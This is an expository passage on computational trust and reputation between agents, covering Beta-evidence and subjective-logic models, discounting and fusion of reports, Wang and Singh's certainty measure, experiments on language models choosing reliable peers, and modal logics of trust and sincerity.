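Eight good jobs in ten give an expected value of 0.75, and eighty in a hundred give 0.79. The small gap comes from the prior and is a poor measure of the difference in evidence. Other records differ in evidence but have the same expected value. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), which models agents that learn their own reliability, compares the Beta distributions with parameters (2, 3) and (20, 30). Both have an expected value of exactly 0.4, but under a uniform prior the first corresponds to 1 success in 3 attempts and the second to 19 in 48.

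The curves differ in width, with a standard deviation of 0.12 after eight successes in ten and 0.04 after eighty in a hundred. A wider curve means A should revise its estimate more after a new result. One more failure lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.69 in the first case, but only from 0.794 to 0.786 in the second. An agent that knows it has little evidence also has a reason to run a small trial before it hands over an important job.

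A cautious designer might replace the expected value with a lower bound. For high-stakes decisions, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses the lower end of the Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion. This gives 0.49 for eight successes in ten and 0.71 for eighty in a hundred, so a trustee with a short record scores much lower at the same success rate. But the bound combines the trustee's quality and the trustor's lack of evidence in one number. A mediocre agent with 521 successes in 1,000 also gets 0.49, although A has little left to learn about it. To represent quality and lack of evidence separately, A needs at least two numbers.

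### Opinions in subjective logic

*Subjective logic*, which Jøsang developed, represents trust as an *opinion* about a statement such as "B will do the job well". An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1, together with a base rate a. Jøsang and Ismail give a mapping from evidence to opinions:

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

A's opinion of B is therefore b = 0.667, d = 0.167 and u = 0.167. To turn an opinion into a probability, A gives part of the uncertainty to belief, in proportion to the base rate:

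expected value = b + a × u

With a base rate of 0.5, this is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.75, the same as in the Beta model. The two always agree at this base rate, because half of u is 1 ÷ (r + s + 2), which is what the extra success contributes in the Beta formula. A can also recover the evidence from the opinion, since r = 2b ÷ u and s = 2d ÷ u. An opinion therefore contains the same information as the two counts, and u shows A's uncertainty directly.

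This clears up the ambiguity of zero on Marsh's scale. A's opinion of a stranger is (0, 0, 1), and its opinion of a trustee with 50 successes and 50 failures is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Both opinions have an expected value of 0.5, but A knows nothing about the stranger and a lot about the other trustee.

The uncertainty in an opinion is about the success rate, not the outcome of the next job. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, describes this as separating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. After a thousand jobs, A may know that B succeeds half the time, so u is almost zero, but still be unable to predict whether the next job will succeed.

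The number 2 in the mapping is a chosen value. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) calls it the prior weight W and notes that a higher W means more evidence is needed to reduce uncertainty. The uncertainty u falls to one half after W outcomes. The choice of W matters more when an opinion covers many alternatives. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), where language models debate a question, each model divides its belief among its peers, and W equals the number of models. Ten units of evidence then leave an uncertainty of 0.23 in a group of three and 0.75 in a group of thirty. Jøsang had warned against letting W grow with the number of alternatives, because new evidence then has less and less effect.

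### Wang and Singh's certainty

In subjective logic, the uncertainty u = 2/(r + s + 2) depends only on the total number of good outcomes r and bad outcomes s. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust* (2010), argue that it should also depend on whether the outcomes agree. They criticize an earlier formula that has 1 in place of each 2, but their objection applies to both.

Their measure of *certainty* is the distance between A's present curve and the flat line it started from:

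c(r, s) = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(x) − 1| dx

Without evidence, f is 1 everywhere and certainty is 0. As evidence comes in, the curve rises above 1 around the observed proportion and falls below 1 elsewhere. The total area under the curve stays at 1, so the area gained where it rises equals the area lost where it falls, and the factor ½ prevents the formula from counting the same change twice. Certainty approaches 1 as the curve narrows to a spike.

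Wang and Singh explain the idea with a bin of black and white balls. Suppose there are 100 balls, and A knows only that at least 30 are white and at least 20 are black. The proportion of white balls is then between 0.3 and 0.8. The curve has a height of 2 in that range and 0 outside it, so the formula gives a certainty of 0.5, which is also the fraction of balls whose colour A knows.

In the delivery case, the curve is above 1 when θ is between about 0.57 and 0.94. That range contains about 0.90 of the probability, compared with 0.38 under the flat line, so certainty is the difference, 0.52. Wang and Singh divide this certainty between belief and disbelief in proportion to the good and bad outcomes. B's record gives b = 0.42, d = 0.10 and u = 0.48, a much higher uncertainty than the 0.167 in subjective logic.

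In their model, the probability of a good outcome is b ÷ (b + d), which is 0.8 for B rather than 0.75. Their earlier *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* (2007) used the Beta model's expected value. They changed the formula because an agent that weakens a report from a doubtful source may have less than one outcome's worth of evidence left, and the two extra outcomes in the Beta formula would then outweigh that evidence.

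Wang and Singh prove that pairs of counts correspond one to one with triples of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. To go from a triple to the evidence, A takes b ÷ (b + d) as the proportion of good outcomes and looks for the total number of outcomes that gives a certainty of 1 − u. Only one total does so, because certainty rises steadily from 0 towards 1 as the total grows and the proportion stays fixed. No formula for this total is known, so a program finds it by repeatedly halving the range of possible totals. The mapping is useful for combining reports, which are easy to add as counts and easy to weaken as triples.

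Agents must agree on which mapping they use, because the triple (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) represents four successes and four failures in subjective logic but about eighty of each in Wang and Singh's model.

### Ignorance and conflict

The two models differ most clearly on records of the same length with different amounts of conflict. The table gives each model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus certainty in Wang and Singh's model.

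| Good, bad | Expected value (Beta) | Uncertainty, subjective logic | Uncertainty, Wang and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 8, 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 8, 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 80, 20 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Subjective logic assigns the same uncertainty to four successes and four failures as to eight successes and no failures. In Wang and Singh's model, certainty is 0.41 for the first record and 0.68 for the second. They prove that, for a fixed number of outcomes, certainty is lowest when good and bad outcomes are equal in number and rises as either kind comes to predominate. The abstract of the 2007 paper mistakenly states that certainty increases with conflict, but the theorem in the body of that paper and the whole of the 2010 paper state that it decreases.

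Certainty can even fall as evidence grows. It is 0.72 after ten failures in a row and drops to 0.56 after ten successes follow. In subjective logic, uncertainty falls from 0.17 to 0.09 over the same ten successes.

Wang and Singh's measure has a sound statistical basis, because eight successes in eight jobs give a more precise estimate of the success rate than four in eight. The standard deviation of the curve is 0.09 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. But their uncertainty combines ignorance with conflict. It is 0.62 after two successes and no failures, and 0.59 after four of each, although A has seen four times as many jobs in the mixed record. In subjective logic, u measures only ignorance, and conflict appears as similar values of b and d. A can recover the counts from either triple, but the choice matters if A looks only at u when deciding whether to collect more evidence. In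 subjective logic, u depends on how much evidence A has, while in Wang and Singh's measure it depends on how precisely A knows the success rate.

A cannot tell from either measure that the model itself is wrong. Ten failures followed by ten successes suggest that the trustee has changed, but both measures give the same result as they would if successes and failures had alternated.

Wang and Singh also tested their model on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, using each seller's past ratings to predict the next one. Their model had the lowest error for all five. For one seller, its error was 0.39, compared with 0.47 for a plain average and 0.56 for Jøsang's model. The comparison is unfair to Jøsang, because Wang and Singh used belief b as his model's prediction, whereas he uses b + a × u. The test is therefore weak evidence for their definition of certainty, which rests mainly on the mathematical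 argument.

### Belief masses and Dempster's rule

*An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) represents ignorance with *Dempster–Shafer theory*, a mathematical theory of evidence that subjective logic extends. An agent divides a total *mass* of 1 among three options: B is trustworthy, B is not trustworthy, and the set containing both possibilities. Mass on the set is uncommitted, and a new agent has all of its mass there, so a lack of belief in B does not imply a belief that B is bad.

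A Beta distribution can distinguish a stranger from a trustee with a long mixed record, because it is flat for the stranger and has a sharp peak at 0.5 for the trustee. Yu and Singh argue that Bayesian methods cannot make this distinction because they have to represent ignorance by equal probabilities, but that is true only of methods that use a single probability.

Their own way of assigning masses has a more serious gap, because it doesn't distinguish a few ratings from many. The trustor rates each service from 0 to 1 and sets an upper and a lower threshold. The share of ratings above the upper threshold is the mass for trustworthy, the share below the lower threshold is the mass for untrustworthy, and the rest is uncommitted. If A rates B's eight good jobs 1 and its two bad jobs 0, the masses are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Eighty good jobs in a hundred give the same masses. A single good job moves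 all of the mass from uncommitted to trustworthy, as if A needed no more evidence. The uncommitted mass therefore measures the share of middling ratings, and it reflects a shortage of evidence only when there is none.

Yu and Singh combine the masses of different witnesses with *Dempster's rule*, which multiplies every mass of one witness by every mass of the other and assigns each product to whatever the two options have in common. The rule then discards the products of options that contradict each other and scales up the rest to sum to 1. If one witness assigns 0.8 to B being trustworthy and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, and another assigns 0.9 and leaves 0.1, the combined masses are 0.98 for trustworthy and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 uncommitted.

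The rule can give badly wrong results when witnesses strongly disagree. In a well-known example that Wang and Singh retell, one doctor gives a patient a 79% chance of meningitis, 20% of a brain tumour and 1% of neither. Another gives 79% for concussion, 20% for a tumour and 1% for neither. Meningitis and concussion contradict each other, so the rule discards their product, which is the largest. The tumour's product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and all the remaining products, including the tumour's, add up to 0.056. When these are scaled to sum to 1, the tumour has a probability of about 0.72, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

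Wang and Singh's method gives a much more sensible 0.21, but they first reduce the question to "tumour" or "not a tumour", on which the doctors agree. Dempster's rule gives 0.06 for the same reduced question, so the alarming result depends on how the possibilities are divided. In *Evidence-Based Trust in Distributed Agent Systems* (2009), Wang later extended the certainty measure to outcomes with more than two values and introduced a new combination rule meant to handle conflict better.

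When a question has only two answers, Dempster's rule can reduce A's apparent ignorance even though the witnesses contradict each other. Suppose one witness assigns 0.99 to B being trustworthy, another assigns 0.99 to B being untrustworthy, and each leaves 0.01 uncommitted. Combining their reports gives almost 0.50 to each side and leaves only 0.005 uncommitted, half of what either witness had alone.

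## Weighing what other agents report

Dempster's rule treats all witnesses as equally reliable, although their reliability varies. In the delivery case, C was wrong in two of the eight reports that A could check, so A has reason to give C's report on B less weight before combining it with A's own evidence. A must also check that its trust in C applies to this kind of report.

### When trust can pass along a chain

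In an example from Jøsang, Alice trusts Bob to mind her child, and Bob trusts Eric to repair his car. This gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child, since Bob trusts him only with cars. It also gives her no reason to trust Eric with her car, because she trusts Bob as a child-minder and may not trust his judgment of mechanics.

If Bob trusts Eric to repair cars, that trust can pass to Alice if she trusts Bob to know a good mechanic and to give his honest opinion. Alice's trust in Bob is *referral trust*, and Bob's trust in Eric is *functional trust*. Both have the same scope, car repair. The chain can be longer, for example if Bob knows no mechanics himself but trusts Claire to recommend one. In a valid chain, the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust.

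Trust in C's reports and trust in C's deliveries need separate evidence. The eight reports that A checked show how well C reports. If C had also delivered data for A, those jobs would show how well C delivers. Many reputation systems assume that agents who trade honestly also rate others honestly. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) rejects this assumption because it often fails in practice.

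Jøsang also requires agents to pass on only first-hand experience. If C had learned about ten of the 20 jobs in its report from A, A would count its own experience of those jobs twice. If the two agents kept exchanging reports, each could become more and more confident about B without dealing with B again. Google's PageRank algorithm, which ranks web pages by the links to them, can do without this requirement because it divides the weight of each referral by the number of referrals its source gives.

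### Discounting and fusion

A's record of C, with six reports right and two wrong, gives the opinion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), in the order belief, disbelief and uncertainty. C's record of B, with 18 good jobs and two bad ones, gives (0.818, 0.091, 0.091). The standard discounting rule in subjective logic multiplies C's belief and disbelief by A's belief in C, and assigns everything else to uncertainty:

b = b_C × b_B

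d = b_C × d_B

u = d_C + u_C + b_C × u_B

Here the subscript C marks A's opinion of C, and the subscript B marks C's opinion of B. The discounted report is (0.491, 0.055, 0.455). A's disbelief in C becomes uncertainty about B. If A fully disbelieved C, A would be completely uncertain about B rather than believe the opposite of the report.

A then combines the discounted report with its own record by *cumulative fusion*, which adds up the evidence behind the two opinions. The discounted report corresponds to 2.16 good jobs and 0.24 bad ones. Adding A's own eight good jobs and two bad ones brings the totals to 10.16 and 2.24, which give the opinion (0.706, 0.156, 0.139) and an expected value of 0.775. A's estimate was 0.750 without the report and would have been 0.844 if A had taken all 20 reported jobs at face value.

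A can also fuse two opinions directly, without converting them to counts:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

The formula for d has the same form as the formula for b. Each belief is multiplied by the other opinion's uncertainty, so the more certain opinion has more influence. The two opinions must rest on independent evidence, because fusion would otherwise count any shared evidence twice.

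### The split-report objection

Škorić and colleagues object that the two operations do not fit together, because fusion adds evidence while discounting multiplies opinions. The mismatch shows up when we convert discounted reports back to counts. If C reports n jobs, the number that survives discounting is

2 × b_C × n ÷ (2 + (1 − b_C) × n)

For C's 20 jobs this is 2.4. The surviving share shrinks as the report gets longer, so C's influence depends on how it divides its evidence among reports.

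| How C sends its 20 jobs | Good jobs carried over | Bad jobs carried over | A's estimate after fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| one report of 20 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 0.775 |
| two reports of 10, each with 9 good and 1 bad | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.788 |
| twenty reports of 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.818 |

In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob studies the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and Tuesday, and tells Alice his opinion for each day and his combined opinion. Alice should reach the same conclusion whether she discounts the two daily opinions separately or the combined one, but with their figures, her uncertainty is 0.35 the first way and 0.45 the second.

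The formula also limits how much a report can count. As n grows, the number of surviving jobs approaches 2 × b_C ÷ (1 − b_C), which is 3 for C. A report of 200 jobs from C would count as 2.93 jobs, and no report from C could count for more than 3. If all six of the reports A checked had been right, the limit would be 6, the same as the number of correct reports. Škorić and colleagues put the limit in such cases at a quarter of this because of an algebra error, but their objection still holds.

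Subjective logic handles the split report by requiring each trust link to appear only once in a calculation, so A has to fuse C's reports before discounting them. This works for a single reporter, but in some networks the paths between agents cross in such a way that no calculation can include every link without repeating one. Loops cause the same problem. The usual remedy is to remove links until none has to be repeated, which loses the evidence on the removed links.

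One advantage of the ceiling is that it limits the damage from invented evidence. C can claim 2,000 jobs as easily as 20, but under the standard rule it gains almost nothing from the larger claim. However, if A discounts each report separately as it arrives, C can avoid the ceiling by sending 2,000 reports of one job each, which together count as 1,000 jobs.

### Scaling the evidence itself

Škorić and colleagues propose a repair called *Evidence-Based Subjective Logic*, in which A multiplies the counts in C's report by a fraction g that depends on A's opinion of C. If g is A's belief in C, 0.6, then C's 18 good and two bad jobs become 10.8 and 1.2. Fusing these with A's own record gives 18.8 and 3.2, and an expected value of 0.825. Splitting the report makes no difference, because 0.6 × 9 added twice is the same as 0.6 × 18.

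The repair also works in networks with crossing paths and loops. In one test, Škorić and colleagues gave an agent at the far end of a network 10 good outcomes and 90 bad ones, then raised the number of bad outcomes to 900. With the new rule, the bad evidence that reached the first agent rose from 37 to 375. With the standard rule, and one link removed to avoid double counting, it rose only from 0.28 to 0.32.

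Škorić and colleagues also used data from Tribler, a file-sharing program, with 10,364 nodes grouped into 200 clusters. With g equal to belief, repeated calculation settled on stable values after 47 rounds, while a naive version of the standard rule had not settled after 1,000. These tests show that the method is practical, but not that its estimates are more accurate, because, as the researchers acknowledge, there was no true answer to compare them with.

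The drawback of the repair is that someone has to choose g. Škorić and colleagues discuss several options, which give different results in the delivery case.

| Choice of g | Value for C | A's estimate after fusion |
|---|---|---|
| belief in C | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| expected value of A's opinion of C | 0.70 | 0.831 |
| square root of belief in C | 0.77 | 0.835 |
| number of C's right reports ÷ 100 | 0.06 | 0.764 |

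The second choice gives strangers the benefit of the doubt, counting half of a complete stranger's evidence when the base rate is 0.5. An advantage of the last choice is that A can combine two separate bodies of evidence about C before or after discounting and get the same result. But this choice ignores C's wrong reports, and the designer must pick a divisor larger than any count of right reports in the system. The 100 in the table is an arbitrary example. In the Tribler data, this choice lost most of the evidence.

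Scaling also removes the ceiling and the protection it provided. If C claimed 2,000 jobs with 90% success, 1,200 of them would be weighed against A's own ten, and A's estimate would rise to 0.90, compared with 0.78 under the standard rule. Škorić and colleagues left such attacks for future work. A system that scales evidence therefore needs a separate limit on how much evidence an agent can plausibly claim.

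Neither rule models how C's reports go wrong. A records whether each report as a whole was right or wrong. If C's wrong reports are entirely made up, its report on B contains evidence from either 20 jobs or none. Multiplying by 0.6 would suit a reporter that gets some individual jobs wrong in every report. Still, Škorić and colleagues are right that A's conclusion should not depend on how many messages C uses to send the same evidence.

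### A comparison of discounting rules

*Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) starts from requirements for a discounting rule. If a source is completely certain of a statement, the trustor's opinion of the statement should equal its opinion of the source. If the source is completely uncertain, the trustor should be too. The trustor should never believe the statement more than it believes the source. The standard rule meets the last two requirements but fails the first, because it turns disbelief in the source into uncertainty.

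Škorić and colleagues reject the first and last requirements. In subjective logic, complete certainty stands for an infinite amount of evidence, and any fraction of that is still infinite. The first requirement also has an odd consequence in the delivery case. If C were certain that B was good, A would have to disbelieve in B to a degree of 0.2, only because C had sometimes been wrong about other things. This disbelief makes sense if a wrong report means that the opposite is true, but C may just have been guessing.

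Cerutti and colleagues proposed four rules that meet all three requirements. The simplest, which they call naive, multiplies A's whole opinion of C by C's belief in B, then adds C's disbelief and uncertainty. For C's report it gives (0.491, 0.255, 0.255), with an expected value of 0.62, compared with 0.72 under the standard rule. Its weakness is that if a source is certain of a negative verdict, the trustor becomes equally certain, however little it trusts the source. The other three rules treat an opinion as a point in a triangle and move C's opinion into the region where belief does not exceed A's belief in C. They differ in how much uncertainty the result can have.

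Cerutti and colleagues compared the rules by simulating networks of 50 agents. Each agent had a random probability of answering truthfully, and a 5% to 25% chance of a connection to any other agent. Agents first questioned their neighbours between 2 and 29 times and formed opinions of them. One agent, the explorer, then asked its neighbours for their opinions of agents it did not know. A neighbour gave its real opinion or, when untruthful, a random one. Cerutti and colleagues measured how far the explorer's opinions were from the agents' actual probabilities of answering truthfully, across 12,500 explorations.

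One measure of error is the difference in expected value, and the other is the geometric distance between the explorer's opinion and a perfect opinion with no uncertainty. The table gives median errors, with those of the standard rules from the same runs in brackets.

| New discounting rule | Error in expected value | Geometric distance |
|---|---|---|
| first triangle rule | 0.141 (0.144) | 0.415 (0.585) |
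| naive rule | 0.156 (0.155) | 0.454 (0.608) |
| second triangle rule | 0.143 (0.142) | 0.457 (0.584) |
| third triangle rule | 0.163 (0.145) | 0.607 (0.593) |

Only the first triangle rule did better on both measures. It reduced the median error by 2% in expected value and by 29% in geometric distance. Cerutti and colleagues describe its results as 5% and 56% closer to the truth, but these percentages measure how consistently it ranked ahead of the standard rules in paired comparisons.

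The larger figure arises because the standard rule is designed to add uncertainty when the source is doubtful. The perfect opinion has no uncertainty, so the geometric measure counts any that remains as an error. For an agent that decides by expected value, the best new rule made almost no difference.

The experiment also cannot show how much of the change is due to discounting, because Cerutti and colleagues tested their discounting rules only together with a new fusion rule, which takes a weighted average of the opinions. Under this rule, two identical reports from equally trusted sources leave the uncertainty unchanged, whereas cumulative fusion would reduce it.

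### Learning how far to trust a reporter

A judges C by counting C's right and wrong reports, but a reported success rate is rarely exactly right. If C reports a success rate of 0.76 for B and A later observes 0.80, A needs a way to score the report.

TRAVOS, a trust model that Teacy and colleagues introduced in 2006, scores a report by comparing it with what the trustor then experienced. According to *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2014), the trustor treats the report as a Beta distribution and divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. It then finds the interval that contains its own observed success rate. The report's accuracy is the share of the distribution in that interval.

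Suppose A uses five equal intervals to score C's report of 18 good jobs in 20. If A observes a success rate of 0.81, it gives the report an accuracy of 0.82, because 0.82 of the report's distribution lies between 0.8 and 1. If A observes 0.79, the accuracy is 0.18. Wang and colleagues criticize TRAVOS because someone has to choose the number of intervals, and because it assumes that agents never change their behaviour.

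They also argue that TRAVOS is too harsh on reports based on a lot of evidence. They illustrate the problem with a similar method, which compares how plausible the observed rate and the reported rate are, given the report. Suppose a provider has 800 successes in 1,000 jobs, and a reporter claims 190 in 250. The reported rate of 0.76 is close to 0.80, but the distribution for 250 jobs is so narrow that the method gives the report an accuracy of only about 0.3.

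Their own method measures the average distance between the report's distribution and the observed rate α. For a report of r′ good and s′ bad outcomes, with m the expected value of its distribution and v the variance, the accuracy is

q = 1 − √((α − m)² + v)

The trustor then multiplies q and 1 − q by the certainty of the report and the certainty of its own observations, and adds the results to its counts of right and wrong reports, respectively. It also applies a forgetting factor to its old counts.

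A can use its own ten jobs with B to score C's report in this way. The observed rate is 0.8, the report's expected value is 0.86, and q is 0.90. By Wang and Singh's measure, the certainty is 0.69 for the report and 0.52 for A's record. A credits C with about a third of a right report and 0.03 of a wrong one. A changes its assessment of C only slightly because ten jobs are too few to judge C by.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with a provider that succeeded 90% of the time and two reporters, one of which turned bad after 50 steps. The client's estimate of the provider then fell to about 0.71, but returned to about 0.88 within five steps. Its trust in the bad reporter fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in about ten steps. A client can correct itself this quickly only if it keeps dealing with the provider, because it has nothing else to check the reports against. In a broader test with six patterns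 of reporter behaviour, the method's prediction errors did not differ significantly from those of simpler methods.

In another simulation, a reporter began to inflate its evidence, for example by reporting four good outcomes and one bad as 40 and 10. Wang and colleagues found that their method lowered the client's trust in this reporter, while the other methods did not. This result is hard to reconcile with their formula. If the observed rate is 0.8, the honest report has an accuracy of 0.82, while the inflated report has an accuracy of 0.94 because its distribution is narrower. The inflated report also has a higher certainty, so the reporter gets more credit. Although the formula penalizes a reporter for a wrong success rate, it rewards exaggerating the evidence for the right one. A designer who scales evidence as Škorić and colleagues propose could not rely on this formula to catch exaggeration.

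### How well language models choose among peers

Agents built on language models face the same problem when they consult one another. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether a model can learn from past rounds which peers to rely on. The model sees several earlier questions with each peer's answers, then a new question with the peers' new answers. Nobody tells it which earlier answers were right, so it has to judge them itself, whereas A could check C's reports against what happened.

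Models that received all this in a single prompt made little use of the history. Zhou and colleagues trained small models with two peers, one always right in the past and the other always wrong, and then swapped the peers' reliability for the final question. The swap should have made a model that relied on the history much less accurate, but when the peers' reasoning was visible, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming problems. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on programming. The model relied heavily on its peers, but its assessment of them depended mainly on their latest answers.

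Epistemic Context Learning separates judging the peers from answering the question. The model first receives only the history and summarizes how reliable each peer is, or identifies the most reliable one. It then answers the new question using this summary in place of the history. The model therefore cannot judge the peers by how convincing their latest answers sound.

In the main experiments, each model had four peers and five past rounds. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, models picked the reliable peer in 82% to 100% of cases, compared with 25% for a random guess. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked the reliable peer in 85% to 92.5% of cases, while two small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen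 3-8B, did so in 40% to 52.5%. This gap is consistent with the idea that a model must understand the earlier questions to judge who answered them well.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the small models by reinforcement learning, with one reward for naming the right peer and another for answering correctly. The reward for naming the right peer clearly helped in the earlier two-peer setting. When only the peers' final answers were visible, Qwen 2.5-3B trained with this reward reached 81.1% accuracy on mathematics and 89.2% on programming, compared with 75.7% and 77.0% after two-step training that rewarded only correct answers.

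The gains were less consistent when there were four peers. The next table gives accuracy in the adversarial version when the peers showed only their answers and the model had to name the most reliable peer.

| Model and test | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | With peers, untrained | With peers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 67.8% | 70.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 67.8% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
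| Qwen 3-4B, GPQA | 60.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B, GPQA | 45.0% | 52.5% | 35.0% | 50.0% |

Training helped Qwen 3-8B most. But on GPQA, the trained model did no better with its peers than alone, even though one of the peers was always right. The test sets had only 90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA, where one question is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

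A model that relies on a peer's record can also be misled if that peer starts giving wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with the two-step method, so that the peer with the good record answered the final question incorrectly. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell from 97.5% to 35.0% when it saw only the peers' answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 75.0%, which suggests that it relied more on its own judgement of the answers.

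## When an agent should believe what it is told

Discounting and fusion turn C's report into a change in A's probability. But a planning agent often has to treat a statement as simply true. For example, if B tells A that a delivery is finished, A either starts the next job or keeps waiting. Logics of trust specify when A may add a reported statement to its beliefs, and what else A must then accept.

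### Belief and information as operators

These logics use *operators*, which turn a statement into a statement about an agent. If p stands for "the delivery is finished", then Bel(A, p) means that A believes p, and Told(B, A, p) means that B told A that p. One operator can contain another, so Bel(A, Bel(B, p)) means that A believes that B believes p. None of these statements implies that the delivery is finished.

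Logicians formally define belief in terms of the possible states of the world. An agent A believes a proposition p if p is true in every state that A regards as possible. If a delivery is finished in some of those states and unfinished in others, A believes neither that it is finished nor that it is unfinished.

A rule of inference derives a new sentence from sentences that already hold. Under the most important rule here, if A believes p and believes that if p then q, then A believes q. This makes A an ideal reasoner that believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The logics also assume that A never believes both p and not-p.

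### Liau's logic of belief, information and trust

Churn-Jung Liau's logic from 2003, known as BIT, adds the operator Trust(A, B, p), which means that A trusts B's judgement on the truth of p. Its central axiom, as Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, present it, is:

if Bel(A, Told(B, A, p)) and Trust(A, B, p), then Bel(A, p)

A has to believe that B told it p, because messages can get lost and other agents can forge them. An optional axiom, the ideal environment assumption, rules out both problems by supposing that A believes B told it p exactly when B did.

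The axiom also implies that if A believes that B told it p, but does not believe p, then A does not trust B about p. In an example from Dastani and colleagues, an agent needs an interest rate and has found three web services that might supply it. The agent already knows the current exchange rate, so it first asks each service for the exchange rate and stops trusting any service that gets it wrong.

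In BIT, an agent cannot infer from a correct answer that a source is trustworthy. Dastani and colleagues extend BIT so that an agent can trust a service that answers a test question correctly, and can then trust its other statements on the same topic, such as interest rates. They assume that the service has nothing to gain by appearing trustworthy. Even so, a single correct answer is weak evidence. *A Tool for Reasoning about Trust and Belief* (Hunter and Iglesias, 2024) describes software that adjusts trust in a source more gradually, raising it after accurate reports and lowering it after inaccurate ones.

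Logicians disagree about which further rules trust should obey. The table gives the main candidates.

| Rule | If A accepts the rule | What this commits A to |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | trust in B about p brings trust about not-p | believing B whichever answer it gives |
| Transferability | if A believes that B trusts C about p, A trusts C about p | adopting B's trust, even if A has no trust in B |
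| Cautious trust | trust in B about p brings belief that B is sincere and competent about p | a view on why B's word is good |
| Conjunction | trust about p and about q brings trust about "p and q" | possibly trusting B about a contradiction |
| Disjunction | trust about p and about q brings trust about "p or q" | believing B even when it does not say which is true |
| Weakening | trust about p brings trust about whatever p implies | believing vaguer statements that B may make for bad reasons |

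Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for an impartial expert but not for an interested party. If A pays B only for finished jobs, A may believe B when it reports a failure but not when it reports a success. Assuming transferability is riskier still, because it leaves out the referral trust that Jøsang requires for a valid chain.

An agent that trusts another about one statement should not always trust it about a weaker one. Suppose A trusts B about whether a job is finished but not about whether the data are correct. B might say "finished or correct", which is weaker than "finished", only because it believes the data are correct. If A accepted the statement, it would be relying on B's judgement about the data, which it does not trust.

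Li, van der Torre and Yu (2026), in *A Logical Analysis of an Information Filtering Architecture*, prove that an agent that accepts both symmetry and weakening has to trust the source about everything. Their proof starts from a tautology, but any trusted statement will do. If A trusts B about "finished", weakening extends the trust to "finished or cheap", and symmetry to "neither finished nor cheap". Weakening then gives trust about "not cheap", and symmetry gives trust about "cheap", so trusting B about deliveries forces A to trust it about prices.

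Some of the other disputes matter less in practice. Liau rejected the conjunction rule because p and q can contradict each other even if each is possible on its own. Li and colleagues study a filter under which an agent accepts a statement only if it follows from statements the agent has been told and trusts. They show that the conjunction rule never changes what the agent accepts, because an agent that accepts p and q separately can combine them itself. The disjunction rule can change what the agent accepts from a particular message, but not which beliefs a source could induce by choosing its messages.

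### Sincerity and competence

BIT treats trust as a basic notion, so A can trust B without having any opinion about why B is reliable. The logician Robert Demolombe instead analyses trust in a source as belief in a conditional. *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* uses six of his conditionals.

| A trusts B's … about p | if A believes that … |
|---|---|
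| sincerity | if B tells A that p, then B believes p |
| competence | if B believes p, then p is true |
| validity | if B tells A that p, then p is true |
| cooperativity | if B believes p, then B tells A that p |
| vigilance | if p is true, then B believes p |
| completeness | if p is true, then B tells A that p |

With trust in B's sincerity and competence, A can reason its way from B's message to p:

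1. A believes that B told it p.
2. A believes that if B told it p, then B believes p (sincerity).
3. From 1 and 2, A believes that B believes p.
4. A believes that if B believes p, then p is true (competence).
5. From 3 and 4, A believes p.

Both conditionals are necessary. A patient may trust a doctor's competence but suspect that the doctor would hide bad news, and so not believe the doctor's assurance that there is no cancer. Trust in validity lets the patient infer p directly from the message, without believing that the doctor is sincere or competent. For example, the doctor may be passing on the diagnosis of an assistant who is both.

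Vigilance and cooperativity together imply completeness, which makes an agent's silence informative. If the residents of a building trust a guard to notice and report every lift failure, they can conclude from the guard's silence that the lift is working.

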